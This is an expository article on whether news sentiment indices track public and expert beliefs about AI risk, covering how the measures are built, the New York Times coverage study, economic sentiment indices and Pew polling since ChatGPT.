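# Media sentiment as a measure of expert and public beliefs about AI risk

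## What news sentiment, expert surveys and polls measure

News sentiment is a numerical measure of how positive or negative the language of news coverage is, either in one article or averaged over many articles from a day, a month or a year. Economists build such measures for news about the economy, and researchers in several fields now build them for news about artificial intelligence (AI). Often these researchers want to know what people think about AI, and they use the tone of the news as a proxy, a substitute that is cheaper to measure or available more often. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025), for example, says that one reason to study coverage is that it offers insight into how public understanding might be changing. It is an open question whether coverage does offer that insight, and the answer may differ for the public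 and for people who work on AI.

News sentiment is an appealing proxy for beliefs because newspapers appear every day and libraries have kept them. Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson (2020), in *Measuring News Sentiment*, built an index of economic news for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They note that surveys are expensive, often have small samples, and produce monthly results that arrive two or more weeks late. Van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues, in *Almost 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment*, used 200 million pages from 13,000 local American papers to build a measure covering 170 years.

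The gap in the survey record is especially wide for AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published since 2011, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 3.2% on analysis of news media, so researchers seem to prefer asking people when they can. But they cannot now survey what people thought in the 1990s. The New York Times archive lets researchers follow AI coverage from 1986, whereas the Pew Research Center's regular question on whether Americans feel concerned or excited about AI goes back only to 2021.

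### How a tone score is made

Researchers first choose the outlets, dates and search words that determine the news corpus, the set of articles they analyse. Shapiro and colleagues took articles from 16 large American newspapers that the database LexisNexis had labelled as about both the economy and the United States. They dropped articles under 200 words. They also required a word such as "said" or "told", because they reasoned that articles with quotations carry more emotion.

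*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* started with two published lists of technology news sites and kept those with at least 500,000 followers and a dedicated AI page that its software could read. Ten sites qualified, including Wired, CNET and TechCrunch, and supplied 22,230 articles from 2006 to July 2024. Collecting everything a site files under AI picks up articles that a keyword search would miss. But the corpus excludes general newspapers, where a story about automated welfare decisions might appear, so the finding that sentiment was generally positive applies only to the ten technology sites. The effect that the choice of articles has on a result is called corpus selection.

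Researchers also have to choose whether to score a headline, a sentence or a whole article. The software in the technology-site study could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the team cut articles into chunks. For each chunk they obtained the probabilities that it was negative, neutral or positive, then averaged each probability over the article. These averages help distinguish an article that is enthusiastic in one half and alarmed in the other from one that is neutral throughout. A single net score, positive minus negative, would be the same for both. *What's the Tone?*, a comparison of ready-made tools on economic news, found that the tools agreed with human coders no better on headlines than on full articles, so scoring headlines alone may not avoid these problems.

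Either people or software can then score the articles. Shapiro and colleagues had 15 research assistants rate 800 articles from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with instructions to judge the language and ignore whether the economic facts were good or bad. An article that expresses worry about an overheating economy is negative on this scale even though growth is high. People are good at interpreting context, but few research projects can afford to have them read 200,000 articles.

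A word list, or lexicon, does the job mechanically. Each listed word has a positive or negative mark, and the article's score is

tone = (number of positive words − number of negative words) / number of all words.

On a word-list measure, a 500-word article with 15 positive and 20 negative words scores −0.01. Most words don't affect the score. Three popular lists combined covered 9.1% of the words in the San Francisco corpus. Context doesn't affect the score either. A human reader gave the top rating of 5 to a 1991 San Francisco Chronicle article about a welcome "drop" in mortgage rates, but the best word-list model that Shapiro and colleagues tested gave it −0.08. In AI coverage, a list that marks "intelligence" as positive will raise an article's score each time the article uses the term "artificial intelligence".

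The choice of word list greatly affects sentiment scores, according to *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries* (Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2021). The researchers computed 37 scores from eight published lists for 2.2 million New York Times articles. The median correlation between pairs of scores meant to measure positive language was only 0.067, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Many of the scores mostly reflected article length. Nine of the 37 helped to predict later extremes in presidential approval, by the usual statistical standard. Several of those nine were not adjusted for article length, and when the researchers adjusted them, only one of those still helped. It came from a list of "harm" words, nearly all of them nouns and verbs for war and conflict, so it was very likely counting conflict stories and had little to do with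 mood. The same could easily happen with AI, where words like "risk" and "attack" often name an article's topic regardless of its tone.

A trained classifier is software that learns from examples people have already labelled, and it can take account of word order and context. Its accuracy depends on how closely those examples resemble the text it is applied to. The classifier in the technology-site study had learned English from about 58 million tweets, and news reports usually express sentiment less openly than tweets do. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared the methods on Dutch economic headlines. Trained coders and paid crowd workers did best, classifiers came next, and no word list was close to acceptable. Shapiro and colleagues found no such gap between a modern classifier and their best word list, but they had only 100 articles left over for the test.

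Researchers can now give the task to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A written instruction replaces the word list and can be quite specific, such as "rate how favourable this article is to AI, and ignore the mood of everything else in it". The 2021 ranking of people above machines predates today's models and may well not hold for them. Researchers still need to check a sample against human readers, if only because a new model version or a reworded instruction can shift the scores, which halfway through a series would look like a change in the news.

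Last, the researcher averages the articles' scores. Suppose a month's AI coverage consists of 100 articles: 50 product stories at +0.4, 30 neutral stories at 0 and 20 warnings at −0.6. The average is (20 + 0 − 12) / 100, or +0.08. The next month, editors run the same number of product and neutral stories but 40 warnings, perhaps because a parliamentary committee is holding hearings. Now the average is (20 + 0 − 24) / 120, or −0.03. The index has gone from positive to negative, though reporters write as they did before and neither the witnesses at the hearings nor readers have changed their views.

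An analyst could prevent the swing by averaging within each type of story and then giving the three types equal weight. The index would then be −0.07 in both months, but no fact about anyone's beliefs makes one set of weights the right one. Shapiro and colleagues correct for part of this problem by holding constant the mix of newspapers and the split between editorials and ordinary articles. Their index therefore does not move merely because a newspaper with a more negative tone contributes more pieces, but it can still move when the mix of subjects changes.

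### Tone, stance and salience

Tone is a property of language. The sentence "Delightful new AI app charms weary parents" has a positive tone, but it doesn't show what the writer or anyone else thinks about the risks of AI.

Stance is the position that a text or person takes on a question. The headline "Campaigners celebrate wonderful victory as city bans police AI" uses cheerful words that nearly any word list would score as positive, yet the campaigners oppose that use of AI. Conversely, an author who wants hospitals to adopt AI faster may write angrily about the deaths that delay has caused. Polls and expert surveys mostly ask for something close to stance, so a tone index is an imperfect substitute for them even if it scores tone without error.

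Salience is how much coverage a subject gets, whatever the tone. The headline "AI chipmaker to hold annual meeting on Tuesday" has hardly any tone and no stance, but it adds one to the count of AI stories. Agenda-setting theory, which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed in 1972, holds that the news influences which issues people consider important more than it influences what they conclude about them. If so, the amount of coverage an AI risk gets should be a better guide to how many people name it than the tone of coverage is to how they judge it.

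Sentiment also depends on whose stance an article conveys. Much of the emotion in a news report comes from the people in it, which is why Shapiro and colleagues wanted articles with quotations. Source selection, the effect of whom journalists choose to quote, can change the tone of coverage in the same way as the extra warnings in the invented example.

### Whom polls and expert surveys ask

A public poll is a survey whose results the pollster weights to represent a whole population, usually a country's adults. If young people make up a smaller share of respondents than of the population in the census, the pollster gives each young respondent's answers more weight. A poll therefore includes people who follow AI closely and people who have never thought about it in roughly their true proportions, whereas news coverage is not meant to represent the population.

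What a poll measures depends on the question. Biały and colleagues point out that researchers use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust almost interchangeably, although the words mean different things. A person may expect AI to transform society (a perception), dislike the prospect (an attitude) and still use a chatbot every day (acceptance). A tone index could match one of these but not the others. Biały and colleagues also found that people's views vary with the application, with more support for AI that assists doctors than for AI that watches citizens, so an average over "AI" in general hides much of this variation in surveys too.

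An expert survey is a questionnaire put to a defined group with specialist knowledge. Experts on AI are hard to define as a group because the field has no equivalent of medicine's licences and registers. One researcher might survey everyone who published at the main AI conferences, another economists who study automation, and another specialists in AI safety or law. Some would include superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments and who may know little about AI but a lot about estimating probabilities. Each group has a fair claim to expertise on some questions. Knowing how to train a neural network is surely relevant to predicting what neural networks will be able to do in ten years, but less obviously relevant to predicting unemployment.

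Others can check a list of conference authors, but it will miss engineers at AI companies who build large systems and publish little. No census of AI experts exists, so researchers have no agreed population to weight the replies to. The results describe the people on the list who chose to answer, who may be those most interested in the subject. Whether the news is out of line with "the experts" may therefore depend on which list a commentator has in mind.

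### Four kinds of agreement

A proxy can match beliefs in some respects and fail in others. Four are worth separating:

- Agreement in level: the news and the survey show the same balance of opinion. If most people expect AI to do more harm than good, coverage leans towards harm about as heavily.
- Agreement in change: the two move together over time, whatever their levels.
- Agreement in ranking: the two put concerns in the same order, so that the risk with the most coverage is also the one that most people name.
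- Agreement in spread: the two show the same range of disagreement.

The level of belief is probably the hardest to establish, because a tone score of +0.08 has no equivalent in percentages of respondents. Zero is not a safe reference point either. Chan and colleagues note that a neutral article can score somewhat above or below zero until the researcher calibrates the scale, because the positive and negative words in a given list are not equally common in ordinary prose. Change is easier to establish because it needs no common unit. The tone of coverage could be far more negative than public opinion every year and still rise and fall with it.

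An average does not show how widely scores vary. A hundred mildly positive articles at +0.08 each have the same mean as the invented month with its 50 product stories and 20 warnings, so a reader of the index could not tell them apart. Similarly, a middling survey average may come from a population of moderates or from two opposed camps.

### A news index tested against a survey

The economy is a good test case because Americans have answered the same questions about it every month for decades. Shapiro and colleagues compared their news index with the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment. At the time, Michigan interviewers telephoned at least 500 people a month and asked five questions, such as whether the household was better or worse off than a year ago and whether it was a good time to buy furniture or a refrigerator. The index is based on the percentage of favourable answers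 minus the percentage of unfavourable ones for each question.

The news side consisted of 238,685 articles from January 1980 to April 2015. Existing word lists left most of the vocabulary without a score, so the researchers made a new one of about 50,000 words. A ready-made tool first sorted every sentence in the corpus into positive, neutral or negative. Each word w then received the score

S(w) = log [p(w, positive) / (p(w) · p(positive))] − log [p(w, negative) / (p(w) · p(negative))],

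where p(w) is the word's share of all words, p(positive) is the share of sentences that are positive, and p(w, positive) is the probability that the word and a positive sentence occur together. The p(w) terms cancel. What remains is a comparison of how often the word turns up in positive and in negative sentences, allowing for how many there are of each. They combined this list with two older ones and added a rule that reverses a word's sign when a term like "not" comes shortly before it.

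Against the 800 articles that people had rated, the method achieved a rank correlation of 0.49 and accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. For a single article that is poor. But the index averages over 500 articles a month, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. (Errors that all lean the same way do not.)

The monthly index had a correlation of 0.58 with the Michigan survey over the whole period and 0.74 after 2005. Its correlation with the Conference Board's consumer confidence survey was 0.51. These figures are respectable for a comparison between newspapers and telephone interviews, but they only measure agreement in change. The researchers rescaled both series to the same mean and typical variation before plotting them together, which removes any difference in level, and a single number per month cannot show ranking or spread.

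In a stricter test, news from the two weeks before a Michigan release helped to predict that release, and the effect was statistically strong. But consumer sentiment changes slowly, so the previous months' survey results already explained about 91% of the variation, and adding the news raised this to about 92%. For changes from the survey's last reading, adding the news raised the share explained from 6% to 11%, which left most of the month-to-month movement unexplained.

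In *News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19*, Buckman, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) reported that news sentiment began to fall sharply in January 2020, two months before the surveys did. That early signal is very useful for forecasting, but it was wrong as a description of what consumers believed in February, when the Michigan index was still high. The news index also fell further. Over two months it dropped by a little more than three standard deviations (a standard deviation being a series' typical distance from its own average), while the survey dropped by about one. An earlier letter from the San Francisco Fed (2017) suggests why the two measures might differ. Economic news is generally about distinct events, whereas surveys ask people about their attitudes and expectations.

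The San Francisco Fed's *Daily News Sentiment Index* now draws on 24 newspapers, and the bank was still updating it in August 2026. According to the Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026), the index and the Michigan survey have diverged sharply since about 2024. The divergence seems to be mainly due to the survey. Michigan began to move its interviews from the telephone to the web in April 2024, and its index has since fallen well below three other daily measures too, including a large poll that asks consumers the same questions. The Chicago Fed estimates that the Michigan figure is now 25 to 30 points too low. The switch to the web can't fully explain this, since most of the other measures also come from online data. The divergence is nevertheless a reason not to assume that a survey is accurate when using it to judge a measure of news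 sentiment.

A strong correlation also doesn't show why two series move together. Harris and Sojourner (2024) used the San Francisco index in *Is the economic news becoming more negative* to show that from 2018 to 2023 economic news was on average more negative than growth, inflation, unemployment and share prices would have predicted, although the gap had closed by the end of that period. They could not tell whether negative news was lowering consumer sentiment or reporters were writing to match it. Brookings' *Why are Americans so displeased with the economy?* notes that people rely on economic reporting more when they judge the national economy than when they judge their own finances. News tone may therefore be a better guide to beliefs about remote matters, such as catastrophic risk from AI, than to beliefs about the chatbot on one's own phone, but this is only a guess. If news tone and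 survey answers agree because people repeat what they have read, that agreement would be questionable as confirmation.

Researchers have far less data for AI than for the economy. The forecasting test used 284 months of survey results, whereas a handful of yearly AI polls could rise alongside a news index by chance. Reporters and households can also respond independently to the same facts about prices and jobs, but no monthly statistic provides comparable facts about the long-run dangers of AI. The Michigan respondents are ordinary households, so their agreement with the news is not evidence about specialists' views. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that their news measure contained information that expert forecasts did not, and that it moved ahead of the forecasters' consensus. This makes the measure useful for predicting the economy, but it also makes it harder to infer experts' current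 opinions from current news.

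## Thirty years of New York Times coverage, 1986–2016

Pollsters rarely asked about AI before 2015. For a longer record of American opinion, Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used the New York Times in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They called the newspaper "a proxy for public opinion and engagement" and wrote that no other collection of texts reaches so far back.

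Fast and Horvitz gathered every article that the Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million, and split them into paragraphs. They chose paragraphs as a compromise between single sentences, which often refer to AI only as "it", and whole articles, in which readers tend to miss the relevant passage. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. A story about a neural network or a credit-scoring algorithm was included only if it also used one of those terms.

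Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a fee, then read each paragraph. Each worker rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales. The workers also ticked any of 15 hopes and concerns they found in it. The hopes included better healthcare, better education and easier work. The concerns included losing control of powerful AI, lost jobs, military uses and slow progress in the field. The whole exercise cost $3,825.

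The optimism rating comes closer to measuring stance than the previous section's word-list scores do, and Fast and Horvitz point out that ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism. But under their definition, optimism can come from technical progress as well as benefits to society, so a paragraph about a program that beats a chess champion could count as optimistic even if many readers would find the news alarming.

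The yearly figures exclude paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less and group the rest by article. An article counts as optimistic if its average attitude is above 3 and pessimistic if it is below 3. If an article has one relevant paragraph and the three workers rate its attitude 3, 3 and 4, the average is 3.33 and the article counts as optimistic, the same as one that all three rated 5.

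### What the Times printed

AI's share of Times coverage fell after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter" (a slump that followed inflated promises), and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but they note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, where computer scientists had discussed AI's long-term future. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting.

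Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Both kinds multiplied after 2009, but their ratio changed little. Korneeva and Salge, researchers at RWTH Aachen University, later used software to analyse 2,543 Times articles from 1980 to 2020. They also found mostly positive language with little change over time, so the result does not seem to depend on the paid workers' judgments.

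The specific hopes and concerns changed much more. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Concerns about ethics and jobs also became more common. Hopes for healthcare and education grew, while the hope that AI would make work easier or unnecessary became less common. Complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988 and then declined, apart from a recent uptick that included many articles about earlier disappointments.

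Total coverage also grew after 2009, so the number of articles that mentioned loss of control grew faster than their share of coverage. A regular reader in 2015 would have come across the idea fairly often, even though most articles about AI were still optimistic.

The subject of the coverage also changed. Fast and Horvitz identified the Times's own keywords most strongly associated with AI articles in each period. "Space weapons" was among them in the late 1980s, "chess" in the late 1990s, and "driverless vehicles" and "doomsday" after 2010. The steady balance of optimism therefore comes from comparing articles about quite different machines.

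### How reliable the labels are

Workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph had anything to do with AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. If the 70% figure measures agreement between pairs of workers, and if about 70% of the paragraphs were optimistic, two workers guessing at random in those proportions would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them.

But random disagreement can't explain the main result. Careless ratings pull a lopsided ratio towards one to one, so the true ratio may have been higher than two or three to one. A bias shared by all the workers, such as treating any new gadget as good news, would be a bigger problem.

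For the hopes and concerns, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers had ticked it. They chose this rule after checking a single concern, military applications. They read every paragraph that at least one worker had given this label and decided for themselves whether it was correct:

| Votes required | Labels that were correct (precision) | Correct labels kept (recall) |
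|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 18% |

The 100% recall for one vote is true by construction, because Fast and Horvitz did not search the paragraphs that no worker had labelled. They acknowledge that true recall would be lower. They accepted one vote because many concerns were rare, and a stricter rule would have left very little to count.

Loss of control was one of the rarer labels, with 231 mentions in thirty years. If the precision of 0.81 held for this label, about 44 of those mentions would be mislabelled (0.19 × 231). Its precision may well have been lower, since an armed drone is easier to recognise than the idea of humans losing control.

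False labels spread evenly over the articles would make a rise look smaller, so they would not explain the threefold increase. The small numbers at the start of the series are more worrying. The series averages fewer than eight mentions a year, and most of them probably come from the last few years, when coverage was heaviest. The baseline for the 1980s may therefore consist of a handful of paragraphs, and one or two mistakes among them could make a doubling look like a tripling. Fast and Horvitz released the labelled data in 2021, so other researchers can check how much of the rise remains if they require two votes.

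The study's list of concerns also has no label for surveillance, privacy or discrimination, so it could not track them separately, although Fast and Horvitz mention surveillance and racial profiling in their introduction. If the Times had published hundreds of stories about face recognition, they would have shown up only in the general optimism rating.

### From the newspaper to the public

Even perfect labels would describe only what the Times printed. Fast and Horvitz write that the trends in loss of control and ethics "suggest an increase in public belief" that people may soon be able to build dangerous AI. Their examples don't show this. One is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on research, and another is a 2015 article about the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. A newspaper will print more such articles when prominent people speak up more often, even if its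 readers' beliefs don't change.

Some later papers cite the study's results as facts about the public rather than about news coverage. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites it for a marked rise in "public interest" after 2009. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad et al., 2019) cites it as evidence that the public's views stayed optimistic. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang et al., 2021) more carefully describes it as a finding about coverage.

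Fast and Horvitz tried to test whether their results applied beyond the Times, though they acknowledged that this is difficult to do directly. They trained a classifier on the labelled Times paragraphs to recognise the loss-of-control concern, then applied it to every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Its precision was 0.8 on a sample of 100 posts that people had checked. The share of posts expressing the concern followed a similar trend to the share of Times articles.

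This is some evidence that coverage and public views changed together, but only for one concern and about five of the thirty years. Fast and Horvitz give no correlation between the two series. Reddit's users are not a sample of the population, and those who write about AI are presumably unusually interested in it. They also share and discuss news stories, so the posts may have followed the coverage. A classifier based on the vocabulary of lost control could easily count a joke about killer robots as a concern. The test did not cover optimism, so it is not evidence that the public was optimistic by two or three to one.

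Javaheri and colleagues compared news with social media more directly, using articles about robots from 2011 to 2018 and tweets from 2018. Sentiment was positive on balance in both, at roughly the same level, but the spread of scores differed. When the researchers grouped the texts by their word-list scores, about 10% of the tweets fell into a negative group, while the news articles produced no negative group. About three quarters of the articles from Bing News were neutral.

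### What the polls found

Fast and Horvitz also support their findings with two polls. They write that these show more optimism than pessimism, but increasing existential fear and worry about jobs. In the same sentence they note that nobody had conducted such polls over time, and a poll taken once can't show that fear is increasing.

CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) surveyed 1,021 American adults by telephone in February 2016. Asked about the quest to advance AI, 53% called it important, about 20% unnecessary and 15% dangerous, while 4% thought it would make God angry. The 53% is the poll's closest measure of optimism, but it is a weak one, because people can think research is important without expecting it to turn out well. Thirty percent thought artificial intelligence was a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence. Some of the questions were jokes, such as one about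 where to take refuge from a robot army, and none was about whether AI would help or hurt employment.

YouGov conducted the other poll in Britain for the British Science Association. Fast and Horvitz date it to 2015, but the press reported it in March 2016. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reports that 36% of respondents saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) adds that 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Only 28% of men and 17% of women were optimistic about the development of robots. If optimists outnumbered pessimists by two to one, at most about 11% of the public could have been pessimistic, which is hard to reconcile with the 36% who saw a threat to survival.

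Two polls taken near the start and end of the Times series offered a better test. In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good than harm to society, and in the spring of 2015 Monmouth University asked 1,005 adults the same question.

| Effect of AI on society | 1987 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% |
| About equal amounts | 29% | 43% |
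| More harm than good | 39% | 42% |

People who expected more harm than good outnumbered those who expected more good than harm by about two to one in 1987 and nearly four to one in 2015. The Times was publishing two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one. Anyone using its coverage to estimate what people believed would have wrongly concluded that optimists outnumbered pessimists in both years.

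Changes in Times coverage do not match changes in public opinion much better. The 1987 answers add up to 88%, presumably because the other 12% had no opinion. Among people who chose one of the three answers, the share expecting more harm was 44% in both years. The share expecting more good fell from 23% to 11%, and the share expecting equal amounts of each rose by about as much. The balance of Times articles shows no similar loss of optimism. Because there are only two polls, by different firms, we cannot tell when public optimism declined.

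The wording of the question may account for part of the mismatch. Monmouth's interviewers described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", then asked what would happen if scientists managed to develop it, whereas Times articles were often about search engines, cars and other products that already existed. People seem to be warmer towards more familiar machines. Robohub cites European Commission surveys in which 70% of Europeans in 2012 and 64% in 2014 had a generally positive view of robots, much closer to the balance in the Times. But Americans gave pessimistic answers to other questions too. In the 2015 poll, 72% thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 54% thought they would hurt people's quality of life.

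Times readers may also have been more optimistic than other Americans. Monmouth did not ask which newspapers people read, but it did report answers by education and by how much people had heard about AI. Among college graduates, 31% expected more harm and 13% more good. Among the small group who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, the figures were 33% and 19%. Both groups were less pessimistic than the public as a whole, but neither was optimistic on balance.

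Fast and Horvitz also treat the amount of coverage as a measure of public interest. By spring 2015 coverage had been rising for more than five years, yet 30% of Americans had not heard the term "artificial intelligence" and only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments. A single event could reach more people. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a 2011 survey in which 57% had heard at least a little about Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy!. Public interest may well have risen after 2009, but a steep rise in articles does not show by how much.

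We don't know whether public fear of losing control tripled along with the coverage, because there is no comparable figure from before Monmouth's 2015 poll. That poll found that 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists 45 high-quality surveys, and Monmouth's is the only one from before 2017. In Monmouth's poll, worry was about equally common among people who had heard a lot about AI (44%) and people who had heard nothing (47%). This is weak evidence against the idea that coverage was spreading the fear. College graduates had heard more about AI than others and were much less worried (28%), so education could be hiding an effect of the news.

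When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the questions, the share of respondents worried about existential risk had risen to 55%, while answers about whether AI would do more good or harm had hardly changed. Public fear of catastrophe can evidently grow without much change in the overall balance of opinion. The Times series showed the same pattern in an earlier period, which is a reason to give its data on individual concerns more weight than its ratio of optimism to pessimism.

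### Garvey and Maskal on negative bias

Coverage was mostly optimistic, which would surprise many people who work on AI. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes computer scientists who complain in private about relentlessly negative stories on "killer robots". Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the belief that coverage is negative, along with the related belief that negative stories are to blame for public concern. They called the resulting climate the "Terminator Syndrome", mainly because they thought such beliefs could terminate broad public engagement on AI before it began, and only partly because of the film.

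One study analyzed news data from 1956 to 2018 using qualitative methods and Google's Cloud Natural Language, a ready-made sentiment tool. Its evidence did not support the claim that news coverage of AI was negative.

This agrees with Fast and Horvitz, but the two studies are probably not independent. Kelley and colleagues describe their combined material as articles from the New York Times "and associated content", and Fast and Horvitz also used the Times. The early decades can't add much, because Fast and Horvitz found only 40 Times article summaries from 1956 to 1986 that mentioned AI and 247 that mentioned robots. A general sentiment tool also measures the tone of an article rather than its stance.

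How positive AI coverage seems also depends on what it is compared with. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that headlines in popular American outlets became more negative between 2000 and 2019, so AI stories with a neutral tone might have been fairly positive compared with other news at the time. Garvey and Maskal's result is compatible with this, as is a later comparison in *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which found that North American articles about AI were less often negative than articles on other subjects.

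None of these comparisons can show what the public believed. Garvey and Maskal assumed that the public had concerns about AI and asked whether negative news had caused them. Their result weakens that explanation but doesn't show that the public was unconcerned. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good outnumbered those who expected more good by nearly four to one. Coverage over the preceding decades had not been negative on balance, so their pessimism probably came from something other than the average tone of the news. They may have remembered a few alarming stories better than many cheerful ones, or they may have been influenced by films. Kelley and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. In the CBS News poll, only about one in five respondents had seen none of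 the listed AI films, which included *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*.

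## News tone and American concern since ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked Americans six times whether AI makes them feel concerned or excited, and several research teams have scored the tone of news coverage from the same years. Researchers therefore have at least a short series for both public concern and news tone, whereas earlier decades had scattered polls.

### Pew's yearly question

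Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results so far:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
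| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report a sample of 5,023 for 2025 in *How People Around the World View AI*. If the margin was about the same in other years, a difference of less than about 2.5 points between two surveys could easily be chance. Every change in concern since 2023 is within that range. The 14-point rise between December 2022 and August 2023 is well outside it and accounts for nearly all of the change since 2021.

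OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, only two weeks before the December survey. Changes in Pew's method don't explain the rise. In 2021 the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short explanation of them. Pew had dropped this wording by 2022, but the answers hardly changed between those two years. Pew began to interview some people by telephone after June 2024, a year too late to affect the rise.

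The share with mixed feelings fell by 10 points over those eight months and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. Most of the net increase in concern therefore came from the middle. (Individuals may have moved in any direction, since these are only totals.)

Concern about AI stayed flat nationally after 2023, but it moved in opposite directions in different age groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. A single index of news tone could not track both groups, even if it tracked the national average perfectly.

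Pew's question matches a tone score fairly well, because respondents have to weigh good feelings against bad ones. But it is about AI in daily life, so someone who worries about AI causing a catastrophe and someone tired of customer service chatbots can give the same answer.

### Why the tone studies disagree

Published estimates of the share of AI coverage that is negative range from about 5% to about 40%. Much of this gap comes from how researchers scored the texts, especially whether their software could classify a text as neutral.

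In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 24,827 English-language articles published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. They scored the articles' sentiment with a language model whose training data included about 124 million tweets. The model labelled 66% of the articles neutral and 28% positive, which leaves about 6% negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, has similar results, with 18.3% positive and 5.1% negative.

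The 40% figure comes from Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) at Rutgers University. Their paper, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, concluded that fearful language is persistent in AI news headlines. An earlier version of the study, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes the scoring in detail. The researchers collected headlines from Google News for November 2020 to February 2024 and had 67,091 left after cleaning. They used FLAIR, a text analysis tool, to classify every headline as positive or negative. It classified 39.7% as negative and the rest as positive. Even a neutral headline, such as one about a chipmaker's annual meeting, had to go into one of the two groups, so many of the "negative" headlines may have had almost no tone.

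The group also scored the same headlines with three word-list tools. On a scale from −1 to +1, VADER gave an average of +0.175 and TextBlob gave −0.040. AFINN, which uses a different scale, came out positive, like VADER. The headlines therefore look mildly positive or mildly negative depending on the word list.

People's judgments should be more reliable than either tool. Human annotators labelled a random 12,000 of the headlines and marked 1,284 (10.7%) as likely to cause fear, worry, anxiety or concern. This category was broad enough to include a headline saying that OpenAI was aiming to create AI as smart as humans with funds from Microsoft. The annotators counted it because of the questions it raises for society, though an investor might have read it as good news.

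Even on a generous definition, about one headline in ten was frightening. The researchers still called the amount of fear unreasonable because they think a little of it has a large effect, like a pinch of cyanide in a bowl of rice. They may be right, but they have data only on headlines, not on readers. Their disagreement with studies that reached more positive conclusions is partly about how much fear is too much, which counting headlines can't settle.

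### What goes into the corpus

The choice of articles also affects the average tone. Xian and colleagues searched for the names of language models, and about an eighth of their corpus comes from two services that distribute companies' press releases, PR Newswire (1,921 items) and Business Wire (1,155). The New York Times contributed 128 articles. A press release is almost always positive about the product it announces, and few members of the public read it, but it counts as much in the average as a front-page story.

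Xian and colleagues compared groups of outlets on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). American national outlets scored 0.15 lower on average than local and specialised American ones, the group that includes the press-release services. International outlets were in between. These differences and the overall average imply a score of roughly +0.13 for American national outlets. Removing the press releases would therefore make the coverage look less positive, but probably not negative.

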